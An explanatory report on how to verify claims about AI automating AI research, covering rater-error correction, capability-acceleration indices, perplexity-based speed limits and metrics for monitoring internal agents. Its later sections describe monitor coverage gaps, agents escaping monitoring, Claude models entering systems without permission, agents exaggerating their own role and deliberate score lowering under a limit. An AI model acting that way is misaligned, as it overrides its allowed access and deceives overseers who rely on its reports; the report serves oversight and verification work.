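Human supervision may also be limited. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) reports that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. If people approve the output without reading it, AI is doing the work almost alone, regardless of how the work is rated.

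Outside evidence supports the claim that AI wasn't yet working alone on the most important research. The Indian Express article *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* reports that METR found AI was helping mainly as a research assistant, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous contributions would soon play a larger role. The finding doesn't show whether Claude led 26% of the work rather than 15% or 35%.

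### Correcting for the rater's mistakes

Claude will sometimes rate a task wrongly, and the errors don't simply cancel out. Two numbers describe how good a rater is. Sensitivity is the share of truly AI-led tasks that it labels as AI-led. Specificity is the share of all other tasks that it correctly labels as something else. The observed share is made up of correct labels and false alarms:

observed share = sensitivity × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

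Solving for the true share gives

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

If a rater correctly labels 90% of AI-led tasks and 90% of other tasks, an observed AI-led share of 26% means that the true share is 20%. In every 100 tasks, the rater correctly labels 18 of the 20 that AI led and wrongly labels 8 of the other 80 as AI-led, for a total of 26.

The February result suggests that the rater's specificity was higher than 90%. At 90%, it would have labelled about 10% of tasks as AI-led even if AI had led none. Anthropic reported less than 1%, so the rater can have wrongly labelled at most about 1% of tasks as AI-led that month. If the specificity was still 99% in August and the sensitivity was 90%, the true share was about 28%, slightly higher than Anthropic reported.

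| Sensitivity | Specificity | True share when the rater finds 26% |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 99% | 28% |
| 90% | 95% | 25% |
| 90% | 90% | 20% |
| 90% | 80% | 9% |
| 70% | 99% | 36% |

The specificity may well have fallen between February and August, because the work changed. A rater rarely mistakes a task that a person did almost alone for one that AI led. It is more likely to make that mistake when AI did most of the work and a person made a few decisions, and such tasks were probably much more common by August. Agents may also have been writing more of the messages and summaries that the rater reads, and they could exaggerate their own part. Anthropic may also have used a newer version of Claude as the rater for the later months. If specificity fell from 99% to 90%, the true share in August was 20%, and part of the apparent rise since February came from the rater's errors. A verifier therefore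 has to measure the rater's error rate again for each reading.

In a study of how people use Claude Code, Anthropic tested an AI classifier against data that its software records automatically. More than 90% of the sessions that the classifier labelled as creating or modifying code did contain code changes. This check is useful, but it doesn't measure how many such sessions the classifier missed. No software automatically records whether AI "led" a task. Timestamps and the number of human messages would help, but a person has to judge whether a message changed the direction of the work.

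### OpenAI's research intern

Eleven days before Anthropic published its index, OpenAI said it had met its goal of having an "automated research intern" by September 2026. OpenAI defines this as a system that works under human direction and completes clearly specified research tasks, some of which would take a skilled researcher a few days. This is a different kind of claim from Anthropic's because it describes what the system can do, not how much of OpenAI's research it does.

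OpenAI supported the claim with data on how agents performed on tasks its researchers gave them. An AI classifier judged whether each task succeeded and estimated how long it would have taken a person. Success rates generally rose between January and July for both easy and hard tasks. But over the latest six months, more than half of the successful tasks estimated to take a person four to eight hours needed at least one human intervention.

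This doesn't refute the claim, since an intern who works under direction will need some help. But OpenAI named no success rate or intervention limit that its system had to meet, so it is unclear what would have counted as failure. The intervention figure is for tasks of four to eight hours, whereas the definition includes tasks of a few days, which would probably need more help. OpenAI also left out tasks whose outcome the classifier could not determine. Open-ended research often has no clear outcome, so the published success rates may mostly describe work that is easier to judge.

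An outside test gives some reason for caution about what AI can do unaided. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November test in which Kelly Hong gave six models real tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard the organisation expects of an employee, including the two that scored highest on its capability index. However, OpenAI's researchers do different work, and an agent that falls short alone may do well after a person corrects it.

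Readers can't tell from these figures which company has automated more of its research, because Anthropic reports the share of its work in which AI did most of a task, while OpenAI reports whether agents finished the tasks they were given. A task that succeeded after one intervention could be AL3 or AL4, because Epoch AI's definition of AL4 allows a human to correct the course. OpenAI used the task list from Epoch AI's proposal, and Anthropic used the rating scale. If each used both, their figures would be much easier to compare.

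Agents' working hours are no better for comparing the companies. In mid-August, OpenAI's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday. Until June, its agents had worked less in total than its people. Wilmers and colleagues found that agents at Anthropic worked six hours for every hour that employees did, but they counted only interactive agents and studied the whole company, including its sales staff. An hour of agent time also isn't necessarily an hour of research, because the agent may spend it waiting for a program to finish or trying the same thing as other agents.

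### How a verifier could check the ratings

If Claude rates its own contribution to AI research, it may interpret ambiguous records in its own favour, and it may make the same mistakes as a rater that it made as a researcher. A model that was hiding what it had done would be even less reliable. According to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, Anthropic acknowledges the risk of having AI systems evaluate AI-generated work and the lack of a standard method.

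AI can rate all the tasks, and people can then measure its error rate on a random sample. This is more practical than having people rate everything at a company with this many records. Staff are also unreliable judges of how much AI helped them. A verifier could take the next reading this way in five steps.

1. Before anyone rates the work, Anthropic finalises the list of tasks, the rule for dividing work into tasks and the weights. Fixing the weights in advance stops it from choosing the ones that give the best result.
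2. Claude rates every task. The verifier then draws one random sample from the tasks that Claude rated AL4 and another from those it rated lower.
3. Human experts and a model from another company rate the sampled tasks separately. They need to know which parts AI did, but they don't see Claude's ratings or the month that a task comes from.
4. The verifier reports how often the raters agree, and recalculates the AI-led share using the experts' ratings.
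5. The verifier interviews some of the people who did the work, without their managers. It asks who chose the approach, whether anyone read the output before approving it, and which work never reached the records.

Anthropic won't want to send confidential research records to a rival company for its model to rate. The verifier could instead run an open-weight model on Anthropic's own computers. But models from different companies are trained on much of the same text and may make the same mistakes, so agreement between them shouldn't replace the human ratings.

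In an example with invented numbers, Claude rates 10,000 tasks and labels 2,600 of them AL4. The experts check 400 of those and agree with 320 of the labels, or 80%. They also check 400 of the other 7,400 tasks and find that AI led 20 of them, or 5%. The estimated number of AI-led tasks is 80% of 2,600 plus 5% of 7,400, which is 2,450, or 24.5% of all tasks. With a margin of about 2 points for sampling error, Anthropic's 26% would pass, even though a fifth of Claude's AL4 ratings were wrong.

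This treats the experts as always right, so the verifier also needs to know how often they agree with one another. The percentage of tasks they agree on can be misleading. Two raters who each labeled a random 1% of tasks as AI-led would agree on 98% of all tasks, because both would label nearly everything as not AI-led. If they each labeled a random 26%, they would still agree on 62%. Cohen's kappa corrects for chance agreement. It is 0 when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 1 when they agree on every task. Two raters who each label 26% of tasks as AI-led and agree on 80% of all tasks have a kappa of only about 0.48. If experts with full records can't do much better than that, the definition of "leads" needs work before anyone uses it in an agreement between companies.

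The number of tasks that the experts check also matters. In METR's study of time savings, the researcher used an AI judge to estimate how long tasks would have taken without AI, but had only 34 known answers to test it against. A rater that labels all 34 tasks correctly could still be wrong about 8% of the time, and the correction table shows how much difference that can make.

No one has yet published a check of this kind on the index. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that METR's review was separate from the work of the embedded evaluators, who are to monitor measures like the index. Anthropic expects its figures to change if developers agree to slow down, and rivals would then have much more reason to want someone other than Anthropic to check the ratings.

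### Which tasks matter

Even when the AI-led share is accurate, a decision about the next big training run counts the same as any other task of equal weight. Suppose two developers both report 26%. At the first, AI leads most of the work of monitoring training runs and writing reports, but people make all the decisions about what to research. At the second, AI leads about a quarter of the work in every phase, including those decisions. The second developer has handed over much more control of its research.

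Publishing the share for each of Epoch AI's six phases would show the difference. OpenAI has published a similar breakdown of its agents' output. In January most of it was code for research and infrastructure, and by August agents were also doing much more technical troubleshooting and monitoring of training runs. High-level planning was still a minimal fraction. But OpenAI measured output in tokens, and a decision that redirects a hundred researchers may take only a sentence, so a small share of planning tokens is weak evidence that AI has little influence over plans. The records of high-stakes decisions that Chan and colleagues propose would be better evidence.

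Weighting tasks by importance is difficult because people disagree about which tasks are important. Epoch AI points out that nobody knows exactly which ones AI would have to take over before progress sped up dramatically. Some tasks may disappear. For example, researchers write memos so that their colleagues can follow the work, but AI systems may find other ways to share results. AI might also make progress by methods very different from human research, which a list based on today's jobs would miss.

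## Measuring whether AI research is speeding up

Anyone deciding whether a developer should slow down needs to measure how fast its models are improving separately from the AI-led share of its research. That share can rise sharply without models improving any faster, because the extra agents may have to share a limited supply of chips, or may only be making up for improvements getting harder to find. Progress can also speed up while the AI-led share stays flat, because the company bought more chips or its researchers had a good idea.

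Acceleration is the current rate of capability progress divided by the rate in a stated earlier period. If a developer's models used to gain 10 points a year on some scale and now gain 20, the acceleration is 2. People disagree about which scale and which earlier period to use. They have looked for acceleration in benchmark scores, in how fast staff work, and in how well models predict text.

### The slope of a capability index

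A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because models soon score close to 100% on it. A capability index combines many benchmarks into one score. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) borrows its method from educational testing, where examiners compare students who sat different papers. Each model has an ability *C*, and each benchmark has a difficulty *D* and a steepness *a*. The model's expected score on the benchmark is

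score = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

Software finds the abilities, difficulties and steepnesses that best reproduce all the known scores. If a benchmark's steepness, *a*, is 0.1, a model whose ability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%, a model 10 points stronger 73%, and a model 20 points stronger 88%. Old and new models can share a scale because enough models in between were tested on both old and new benchmarks.

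The size of a point on the index is arbitrary. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and the formula determines all other scores. A straight line on the index therefore means steady progress only if the formula is a fair description of ability.

Epoch AI tested whether the rate at which the record score was rising had changed. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that had set a new record. It then tried 5,000 possible dates for a change in the rate. For each date, it fitted two straight lines that met there and measured how far the 17 scores lay from them. The lines fitted best when they met at 8 April 2024. The record rose by 8.3 points a year before that date and 15.5 points a year afterwards, which is 1.85 times as fast.

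Two lines always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also used a test that penalises the extra flexibility. Two lines still scored better, with an evidence ratio of 13.5 to 1. Epoch AI then repeated the analysis on random resamples of the data to check how much the result depended on a few models. The middle 90% of the speed-up ratios ran from 1.3 to 3.1. These results are good evidence that progress sped up, but they give only a rough idea of how much. Epoch AI didn't compare the two lines with a smooth curve that steepens gradually.

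Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* tested for acceleration differently, by fitting several curves to past data and comparing how well each predicted data not used in the fitting. Three of four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, apparently because of reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer.

Whether progress appears to have accelerated can depend on which earlier period it is compared with. By Epoch AI's figures, which describe the same models in both comparisons, the pace in 2025 was 1.85 times that of 2022 and 2023 but no faster than that of late 2024.

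Other choices of method matter as much. METR measured Anthropic's progress on the AECI, the company's own version of the index, and estimated that scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The table shows how the estimate changes with the method. The last row comes from *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong. The other rows come from METR's work, as reported in Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) and Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026).

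| Method | Estimated acceleration |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's models, including the newest unreleased ones | 1.9 |
| The earlier estimate in Anthropic's system card for Haiku 5.5, without those models | 1.7 |
| Models from other developers included | 1.4 |
| Range across different ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| A one-off jump when Mythos arrived, followed by a new slope | 1.63 |

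A one-off jump can look like a faster pace. Suppose a developer's models gain 15 points a year, and then a much larger model adds 8 points at once. Over the year that contains the jump, the gain is 23 points, so progress appears to be about 1.5 times as fast. Over two years it appears to be about 1.3 times as fast, and the apparent speedup keeps shrinking if the old pace resumes. According to dprkay, METR's evidence rules out a jump alone, but a jump followed by a more moderate acceleration fits the published data points quite well.

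The choice of benchmarks also affects the index's slope. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, guesses that Anthropic's index contains more coding and agent tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the top end. Todd would watch Anthropic's index more closely, because coding by agents is more likely to speed up AI research. But a company could tune its models to the benchmarks in its own index, which would make the index rise faster than general ability. A verifier could check for this by adding benchmarks the developer has never seen.

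### When AI is the cause

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's rules for handling dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes it as a doubling of the pace of progress. The doubling must be sustained and caused by AI, so rapid progress alone isn't enough to tell whether a developer has reached the threshold.

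Scores and dates are enough to measure a slope, but attributing it to AI requires an estimate of how fast the same company would have progressed without AI, which nobody can observe. The main alternative explanation is growth in computing power. Claude Mythos scored far above the previous trend, but *Over eight months of progress in two* pointed out that the model belonged to a new tier, larger than Anthropic's earlier models. If its size explained the jump, progress might later return to a slower pace. METR, which saw Anthropic's internal figures, was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration it measured.

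OpenAI's measurements also show a steep acceleration in 2026, but OpenAI attributes this mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and only in smaller part to automation. By contrast, METR tentatively estimates that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. Outsiders don't have the evidence to tell whether the companies really differ or whether the two estimates divide up the credit in different ways.

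Whether a company has reached its threshold can depend on how much of the speedup is credited to AI. Suppose progress runs at 1.9 times the old pace and AI accounts for 80% of the increase. AI then contributed 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old one. But researchers were already using AI in 2024 and 2025, so a comparison with those years leaves out whatever AI was contributing then.

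AI's effect on the pace of research also appears with a delay, because a model can speed up research only on the models that come after it. In its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, published in April 2026, Anthropic argued that even if AI had sped up progress, an earlier model would be responsible, not the one under assessment. Redwood Research replied that this would make the new model more of a risk rather than less, because if a weaker model had already sped up research a great deal, a stronger one should speed it up more.

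### Asking staff how much faster they work

Uplift is how much faster or more productively people work with AI than without it. The easiest way to measure it is to ask them. The Indian Express reports that in informal Slack polls and interviews, Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. That was double what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. METR considered the polls very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individuals doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

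METR's own early-2025 experiment gave it reason to distrust such answers. Sixteen experienced developers supplied 246 real tasks from large projects they knew well, and METR decided at random, task by task, whether they could use AI, so they could not save AI for the tasks that suited it. The developers expected AI to cut the time a task took by 24% and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but AI had increased the time by 19%.

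METR repeated the experiment with newer tools and published the results in February 2026. Developers from the original trial took about 18% less time with AI, and new recruits about 4% less, though the margin of error on both figures included no effect. METR thought the true gain was probably larger. Some developers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI, so the sample was missing the work where AI helped most.

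Both trials are too old to show how much today's agents help, but they are still useful for testing how accurate self-reports are. In 2025 the developers overestimated their own speed by a factor of about 1.5. If Anthropic's staff overestimated by the same factor, their estimate of 12 should have been 8, but nobody knows whether the error is larger or smaller with agents that do most of a task.

Even if an estimate that AI makes some research tasks 12 times faster is accurate, research as a whole would speed up by less. Suppose a project used to take 100 hours, and AI makes 90 of those hours of work go 12 times faster while the other 10 stay the same. The project now takes 10 + 90/12 = 17.5 hours, which is about 5.7 times faster. If 20 of the 90 hours were spent waiting for experiments to run, AI speeds up only the other 70. The project then takes 30 + 70/12 = 35.8 hours, which is only about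 2.8 times faster.

The wording of the survey also matters. In the 17.5-hour version, work that AI can't speed up takes 57% of the researcher's time, up from 10%. If asked what share of their time they now spend on work that AI speeds up, the researcher would answer 43%. An analyst who mistook this for a share of the original 100 hours would calculate a gain of only 1.6 times.

### How much uplift would double progress?

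Redwood Research and Anthropic disagreed over this kind of ambiguity in April 2026. Anthropic's system card for Mythos Preview reported that staff estimated their productivity uplift at about fourfold. It also estimated that doubling overall progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood Research objected that outsiders could not tell what the fourfold uplift meant, and that 40 was far too high on the most natural reading.

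Redwood Research thinks the most natural reading of "fourfold uplift" is that the company would be equally happy to lose its AI if all its technical staff did everything four times faster, including meetings and thinking. It could also mean that AI is worth as much as having four times as many employees, which would be a much smaller benefit because a larger staff is harder to coordinate and many tasks have to happen one after another. Or it could mean that last week's work would have taken four times as long without AI, which can be true even if much of that work was hardly worth doing and nobody would have attempted it by hand.

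Redwood Research used the formula that Kwa later borrowed, with its exponent of 0.55 on labour. It then allowed for larger training runs, which it credits with about a third of all AI progress. If staff work *L* times faster and compute follows its old trend, the pace of progress becomes

*P* = 2/3 × *L*^0.55 + 1/3

Under the formula, staff who work four times as fast would raise the pace to about 1.75 times its old level. Working about 5.3 times as fast would double the pace, and working 40 times as fast would raise it more than fivefold. If Anthropic's fourfold uplift had been real in this sense, the company would have been close to its threshold. The exponent is uncertain, though, and Redwood Research considered values from 0.3 to 0.7 somewhat plausible.

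| Exponent on labour | Pace of progress if staff work 4 times faster | Staff speed needed to double the pace |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.3 times | 21 times |
| 0.55 | 1.75 times | 5.3 times |
| 0.7 | 2.1 times | 3.7 times |

None of these values leads to 40. Redwood Research acknowledged that Anthropic might have meant a result of 40 on a loose staff survey, which could correspond to a much smaller real speedup. If so, Redwood wanted Anthropic to explain that.

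Redwood Research didn't believe the fourfold figure. It guessed, with low confidence, that Anthropic's staff were working about 1.55 times faster, which in the formula raises the pace of progress by less than 20%. It asked Anthropic to publish the survey question and how long people had spent answering it. Ideally, a third party would run the survey. Redwood Research would rather hear from employees who understand the different meanings of uplift than from a random sample, because even a large number of vague answers wouldn't show which kind of uplift people meant.

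Later evidence suggests the guess may have been too low, at least for the months that followed. According to Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress this year by only 1.15 to 1.3 times, well below what METR found at Anthropic in October. With the worked example's staff speedup of 5.7 times, the formula gives a pace of progress about 2.1 times the old one. This is close to METR's result, which is mildly reassuring, but the 90% in the example is invented and the exponent is a guess.

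### How well a model predicts text

Pachocki's proposal for OpenAI and its rivals is to measure progress in pretraining, where he thinks new abilities arise, by testing how well a model predicts text it has never seen. For each token in the test text, the model assigns some probability *p* to the token that actually comes next. Log-perplexity is the average of the negative logarithms of those probabilities over all *N* tokens:

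log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × (ln *p*₁ + ln *p*₂ + … + ln *p*_*N*)

A model that always gave the right token a probability of 1 would have a log-perplexity of 0. OpenAI's test text is a fixed snapshot of its own code, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*. The right-hand column below converts each log-perplexity value into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gave to the right token, assuming natural logarithms.

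| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability of the right token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT | about 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% |
| The model that began producing new mathematics | about 0.76 | 47% |
| The range where Pachocki expects further transformative abilities | about 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% |

Pachocki wants each common limit tied to a specific safety milestone. His example is a successor to chain-of-thought monitoring, which looks for signs of trouble in the reasoning a model writes before it answers. The limits would apply regardless of how much of the research AI had done, so nobody would have to determine AI's share first. He thinks AI could find a rapid series of improvements to pretraining as soon as 2027, and doubts that research on alignment and monitoring would keep up.

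He admits four weaknesses. One is that perplexity doesn't correspond directly to any task people care about. Nobody knew in advance that a model at 0.76 would solve open mathematical problems, so what a model at 0.69 will do is also unknown. Mowshowitz adds that the jump in mathematical ability may not have come from the lower perplexity, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

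Lower perplexity doesn't always mean more right answers either. *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that the model with the lower perplexity can be the less accurate one, if it is confident enough. Suppose one model always gives the right token a probability of 55%, so the right token is always its top choice. Its log-perplexity is 0.60. A second model gives the right token 95% nine times out of ten and 5% the other time, when it ranks a wrong token first. The second model is less accurate, but its log-perplexity is lower, at 0.35.

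Perplexity also misses progress made after pretraining, which is a serious problem if it is used as a speed limit. Reasoning in writing made models far more capable without improving their perplexity. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years later. On Epoch AI's index, GPT-5.2 is 26 points ahead of GPT-4, or about 20 months of progress at the faster pace that began in April 2024. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

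The lowest possible log-perplexity is also unknown. Some of any text is unpredictable, so log-perplexity can't fall to 0, and equal drops don't represent equal progress. If the floor were 0.60, going from 0.99 to 0.91 would remove about a fifth of the remaining avoidable error, while going from 0.76 to 0.68 would remove half. Progress could therefore be speeding up even if log-perplexity falls at a steady rate, and a slowing fall could be mistaken for a plateau.

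Pachocki's remaining worry is that developers train on different data and test on different text, which makes their numbers hard to compare. They also split text into tokens differently. Suppose two models assign the same probability to a passage of 1,000 bytes, with a total error of 200. If one model's software splits the passage into 250 tokens and the other's splits it into 200, their log-perplexities are 0.80 and 1.00. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it splits text, and Mowshowitz reports a concern that the published graph may not correct for this. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI progress, worries that the graph's shape is an artefact of measurement.

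### What a verifier would need to compare companies

In one existing comparison, Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft reported that the company's MAI-2 Base model scored 0.819 on OpenAI's test text, close to the score of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. Microsoft had OpenAI's permission to use the text, and both companies split it into tokens the same way, so the scores are directly comparable. Suleyman called this access a special case and suggested that other companies might need to report bits per byte, which divides the total error by the text's length in bytes instead of the number of tokens. In the example above, both models score 0.29 bits per byte.

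Companies would also need shared test text that none of them had trained on. OpenAI's own code is a poor choice, because OpenAI's models have probably learned its style and rival companies can't see it. A verifier could commission new writing and code after the models finished training, keep it secret, and replace it regularly. The test would need to cover several kinds of text, since a model trained mostly on code will score better on code.

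The verifier must also know which model it is testing. A developer could submit an old base model and keep a stronger one for internal use, so the verifier would have to check the model against the records of the latest training run. Developers won't hand over unreleased models, but a verifier could run the test on the developer's own computers.

Keeping the test text secret prevents a developer from training on it, but the developer could still lower its model's score on purpose. Companies usually want to score well on benchmarks, but under a speed limit based on perplexity, a company near the limit would want its model to score badly. It could make the model's predictions slightly less accurate before the test. The verifier could catch this by comparing the result with the model's performance on other tasks. A model that has GPT-4's perplexity but solves open problems in mathematics should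 raise suspicion, though good post-training could also explain some of the gap.

Tracking the pace at one company doesn't require this comparability, as long as the company keeps the same text and method. Mowshowitz would be content with such figures at first and wants Anthropic and Google to publish theirs. He notes that Anthropic may find this legally difficult until 14 December, when the quiet period after its stock-market listing ends.

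### Does faster progress show up in real work?

In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a post from November 2026, Naam argues that benchmarks are badly misleading because most contain tidy tasks that a computer can grade, while real research is messier. He used data that OpenAI and Google have released about how AI performs on their own work. At OpenAI, the length of task that AI completes 80% of the time grew much more slowly from June to October than forecasts based on METR's benchmark had implied. If he is right, companies can hand more and more work to AI without getting the runaway progress that the charts seem to point to.

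METR partly agrees, acknowledging that Anthropic's index covers tasks that are easy to check and may exaggerate the real improvement. Naam's evidence also has a weakness, because staff choose the tasks. As agents improve, people give them harder and vaguer work, so the success rate can stay flat while ability rises. His figures also show what models can do at OpenAI and Google, not how quickly those companies build the next model. He used little or no data from Anthropic because it has released less detail.

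A milder objection is that Mythos was a single jump and the pace otherwise hardly changed. Mowshowitz considers this a fair reading of the models Anthropic had released, but thinks the unreleased ones contradict it. METR's data on the unreleased models run to October 2026, about as recent as Naam's, whereas Epoch AI's analysis of the bend stops in December 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) report the newest measurements of public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, which METR published on 20 November. They conclude that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure.

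The best evidence for a sustained speedup therefore comes from well-defined tasks at one company, while the best evidence against it comes from messy tasks at two others. A developer could reconcile this evidence by setting aside a few hundred real research problems, giving them to each new model and having people judge the results. Changes in what staff ask agents to do would then not affect the trend.

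## Measuring how well AI agents are overseen

The more research a developer hands to agents, the more it needs to notice when one of them does something nobody asked for. People can't watch thousands of agents at once, so other AI models do most of the monitoring. *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring* (monika_j and Hobbhahn, 2026) describes these monitors as the main oversight of agents at work inside AI companies, and notes that developers often build them from their own internal models. A verifier has to find out how much of the unrequested behavior the monitors catch and what people do when it is caught.

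### What an overseer can count

An online monitor examines an agent's action before it happens and can block it. For example, if an agent is about to delete a database, the monitor checks the command against the agent's task and allows or blocks it. It has to decide within seconds to avoid holding up the agents. An offline monitor works afterwards. It can take longer, read a whole transcript (the record of everything one agent did) and compare several agents, but any damage may already have happened.

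Engadget reported that Anthropic proposed publishing how much agent activity a monitor examines, how long its reviews take and how often it flags something. The table lists three more measures.

| Measure | What it counts | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Share of agent activity that a monitor examines | The total may leave out whole platforms |
| Review latency | Delay between an action and its review | A short average is compatible with a few very long delays |
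| Escalation rate | Share of activity passed on for closer review | It falls when agents behave better, and also when monitors get worse |
| Blocks | Actions that the online monitor stopped | Many may have been harmless |
| Confirmed incidents | Cases that people judged to be real misbehaviour | A developer that looks harder finds more |
| Detection rate | Share of known bad actions that the monitor catches | Test cases may be easier to spot than real ones |

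Counting confirmed incidents, which attract the most attention, has the same weakness as counting the subversion incidents that Chan and colleagues list. OpenAI said in September that it would regularly publish reports of unexpected or unauthorised AI behaviour, and it released six, according to Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. Without knowing the detection rate, an outsider can't tell whether those six cover nearly all the serious cases at OpenAI or a small fraction of them.

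### Anthropic's figures for August 2026

In August about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. Mint reports that every action first passed through an online monitor, usually within seconds. The monitor analysed more than 1 billion decisions that month and blocked one in 47,000. A separate offline monitor flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of the highest-priority cases a week went to human reviewers.

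Blocking one in 47,000 of a billion decisions means about 21,000 blocks, or nearly 700 a day. Only one in 2,000 flagged transcripts reached a person, so AI did nearly all the reviewing as well as the work. The number that reached a person, 50 a week, may also reflect how many cases the staff have time to read. If the number of flagged transcripts doubled and people still saw 50 a week, a verifier would know that staffing determines how many they see.

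Further arithmetic can test whether the figures are consistent. With 30,000 agents running day and night, a billion decisions a month is about one per agent every 80 seconds, which is plausible for agents that often wait for programs to finish. If a sample of activity logs showed an action every ten seconds, the count would be missing most of the activity.

The offline figures are harder to reconcile. According to Infobae's *Anthropic plantea tres mediciones para saber qué tan rápido avanza la IA* (2026), the offline monitor flags one or two cases in every 1,000. If those cases are transcripts, 100,000 flags a week imply that it examines between 50 and 100 million transcripts. But the online monitor covers only about 226 million decisions a week, which would be two to five per transcript, far fewer than an agent makes on a long task. The offline monitor may cover more platforms than the online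 one, or the software may split long sessions into pieces. Either explanation would be innocent, and a definition of "transcript" would resolve the discrepancy.

### Why full coverage doesn't mean good oversight

A monitor that approved every action without reading it would also have 100% coverage. Anthropic's monitor did block some actions, but the number of blocks doesn't show how many harmful actions got through.

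If one decision in a million is harmful, a billion decisions include 1,000 harmful ones. If the monitor catches 90% of those, about 900 of the 21,000 blocks are correct, the other 20,100 are false alarms, and 100 harmful actions go ahead. The published figures would not reveal those 100. These invented cases show that the same 21,000 blocks could also occur in much worse situations.

| Harmful decisions in the month | Detection rate | Harmful decisions blocked | Harmless decisions blocked | Harmful decisions missed |
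|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 90% | 900 | 20,100 | 100 |
| 1,000 | 30% | 300 | 20,700 | 700 |
| 20,000 | 90% | 18,000 | 3,000 | 2,000 |
| 100,000 | 20% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 80,000 |

Anthropic could narrow the range by having people read a random sample of the blocked actions and publishing how many deserved it. That would separate the top two rows from the bottom two. It still wouldn't give the number missed, which depends on the detection rate *d*:

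missed = harmful decisions blocked × (1 − *d*) / *d*

If a monitor correctly blocked 900 harmful actions, a detection rate of 90% means that it missed another 100, and a rate of 50% means that it missed another 900.

The low number of blocks also suggests that the monitor blocks actions only on strong evidence. Even if every block was a mistake, it stopped only about 0.002% of harmless decisions. Engineers would welcome that, since a monitor that constantly interrupts them soon gets switched off. But a monitor set to raise very few false alarms will usually let more harmful actions through than the same monitor on a stricter setting.

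The 100% figure also applies to only one platform. According to Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026), Anthropic maintained as of 15 July that most high-risk internal use took place where it could be monitored, but gave no percentages. The company reviewed only a 0.2% sample of some of its traffic. That traffic included the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models entered real systems without permission.

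If the sampling is random, a single bad transcript has a 1 in 500 chance of review at that rate. An incident would have to span nearly 350 transcripts for a monitor to have an even chance of reading any of them. Full coverage of the busiest platform therefore gives little assurance if the most dangerous work happens on another one.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed these arrangements for METR using only the company's internal report. According to Diario TI's summary, METR agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' still-limited abilities rather than to the safeguards. If that is right, the same safeguards will give less protection as the models improve.

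### Testing monitors with planted cases

The most direct way to measure a monitor's detection rate is to plant a known number of bad actions and count how many it catches. A tester writes scenarios in which an agent does something forbidden, such as copying confidential files, and runs them with fake files on an isolated copy of the system. The tester then mixes the records of these runs into ordinary traffic without telling the staff who run the monitor.

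If the monitor catches 180 of 200 planted cases, its detection rate is 90%, with a margin of error of about 4 points. The overall rate can mislead if the monitor is good at spotting theft and bad at spotting sabotage. If the 200 cases cover ten kinds of misbehaviour, with 20 cases of each, the margin of error for any one kind is about 13 points, so a useful test needs many more than 200 cases. The tester also has to report false alarms, because a monitor that blocked everything would catch every planted case.

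An outsider should write the test cases. The developer's staff know what the monitor checks for, and they could tune it, even unintentionally, until it passes their tests. OpenAI has published a result with this weakness. According to Diario TI, the company replayed the Hugging Face attack through its current monitors and found that they would have raised an alarm more than 30 hours before the agents broke in. This is encouraging, but OpenAI rebuilt its monitoring because of that attack, so the new monitors ought to catch it. Cases that the monitoring team had never seen would be a harder test.

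Even a good test probably overstates how well a monitor will do in practice, because the tester is only imitating misbehaviour, and a capable agent trying to avoid detection might find methods the tester hadn't thought of. Outside testers have found ways for agents to escape monitoring at both Anthropic and OpenAI. At Anthropic, David Rein of METR spent three weeks in March testing part of the system, and he also found a bug that left some activity unreviewed. Anthropic fixed the bug in less than 24 hours. Tests like his find weaknesses that a company can repair, but they don't produce a rate that anyone could compare from month to month.

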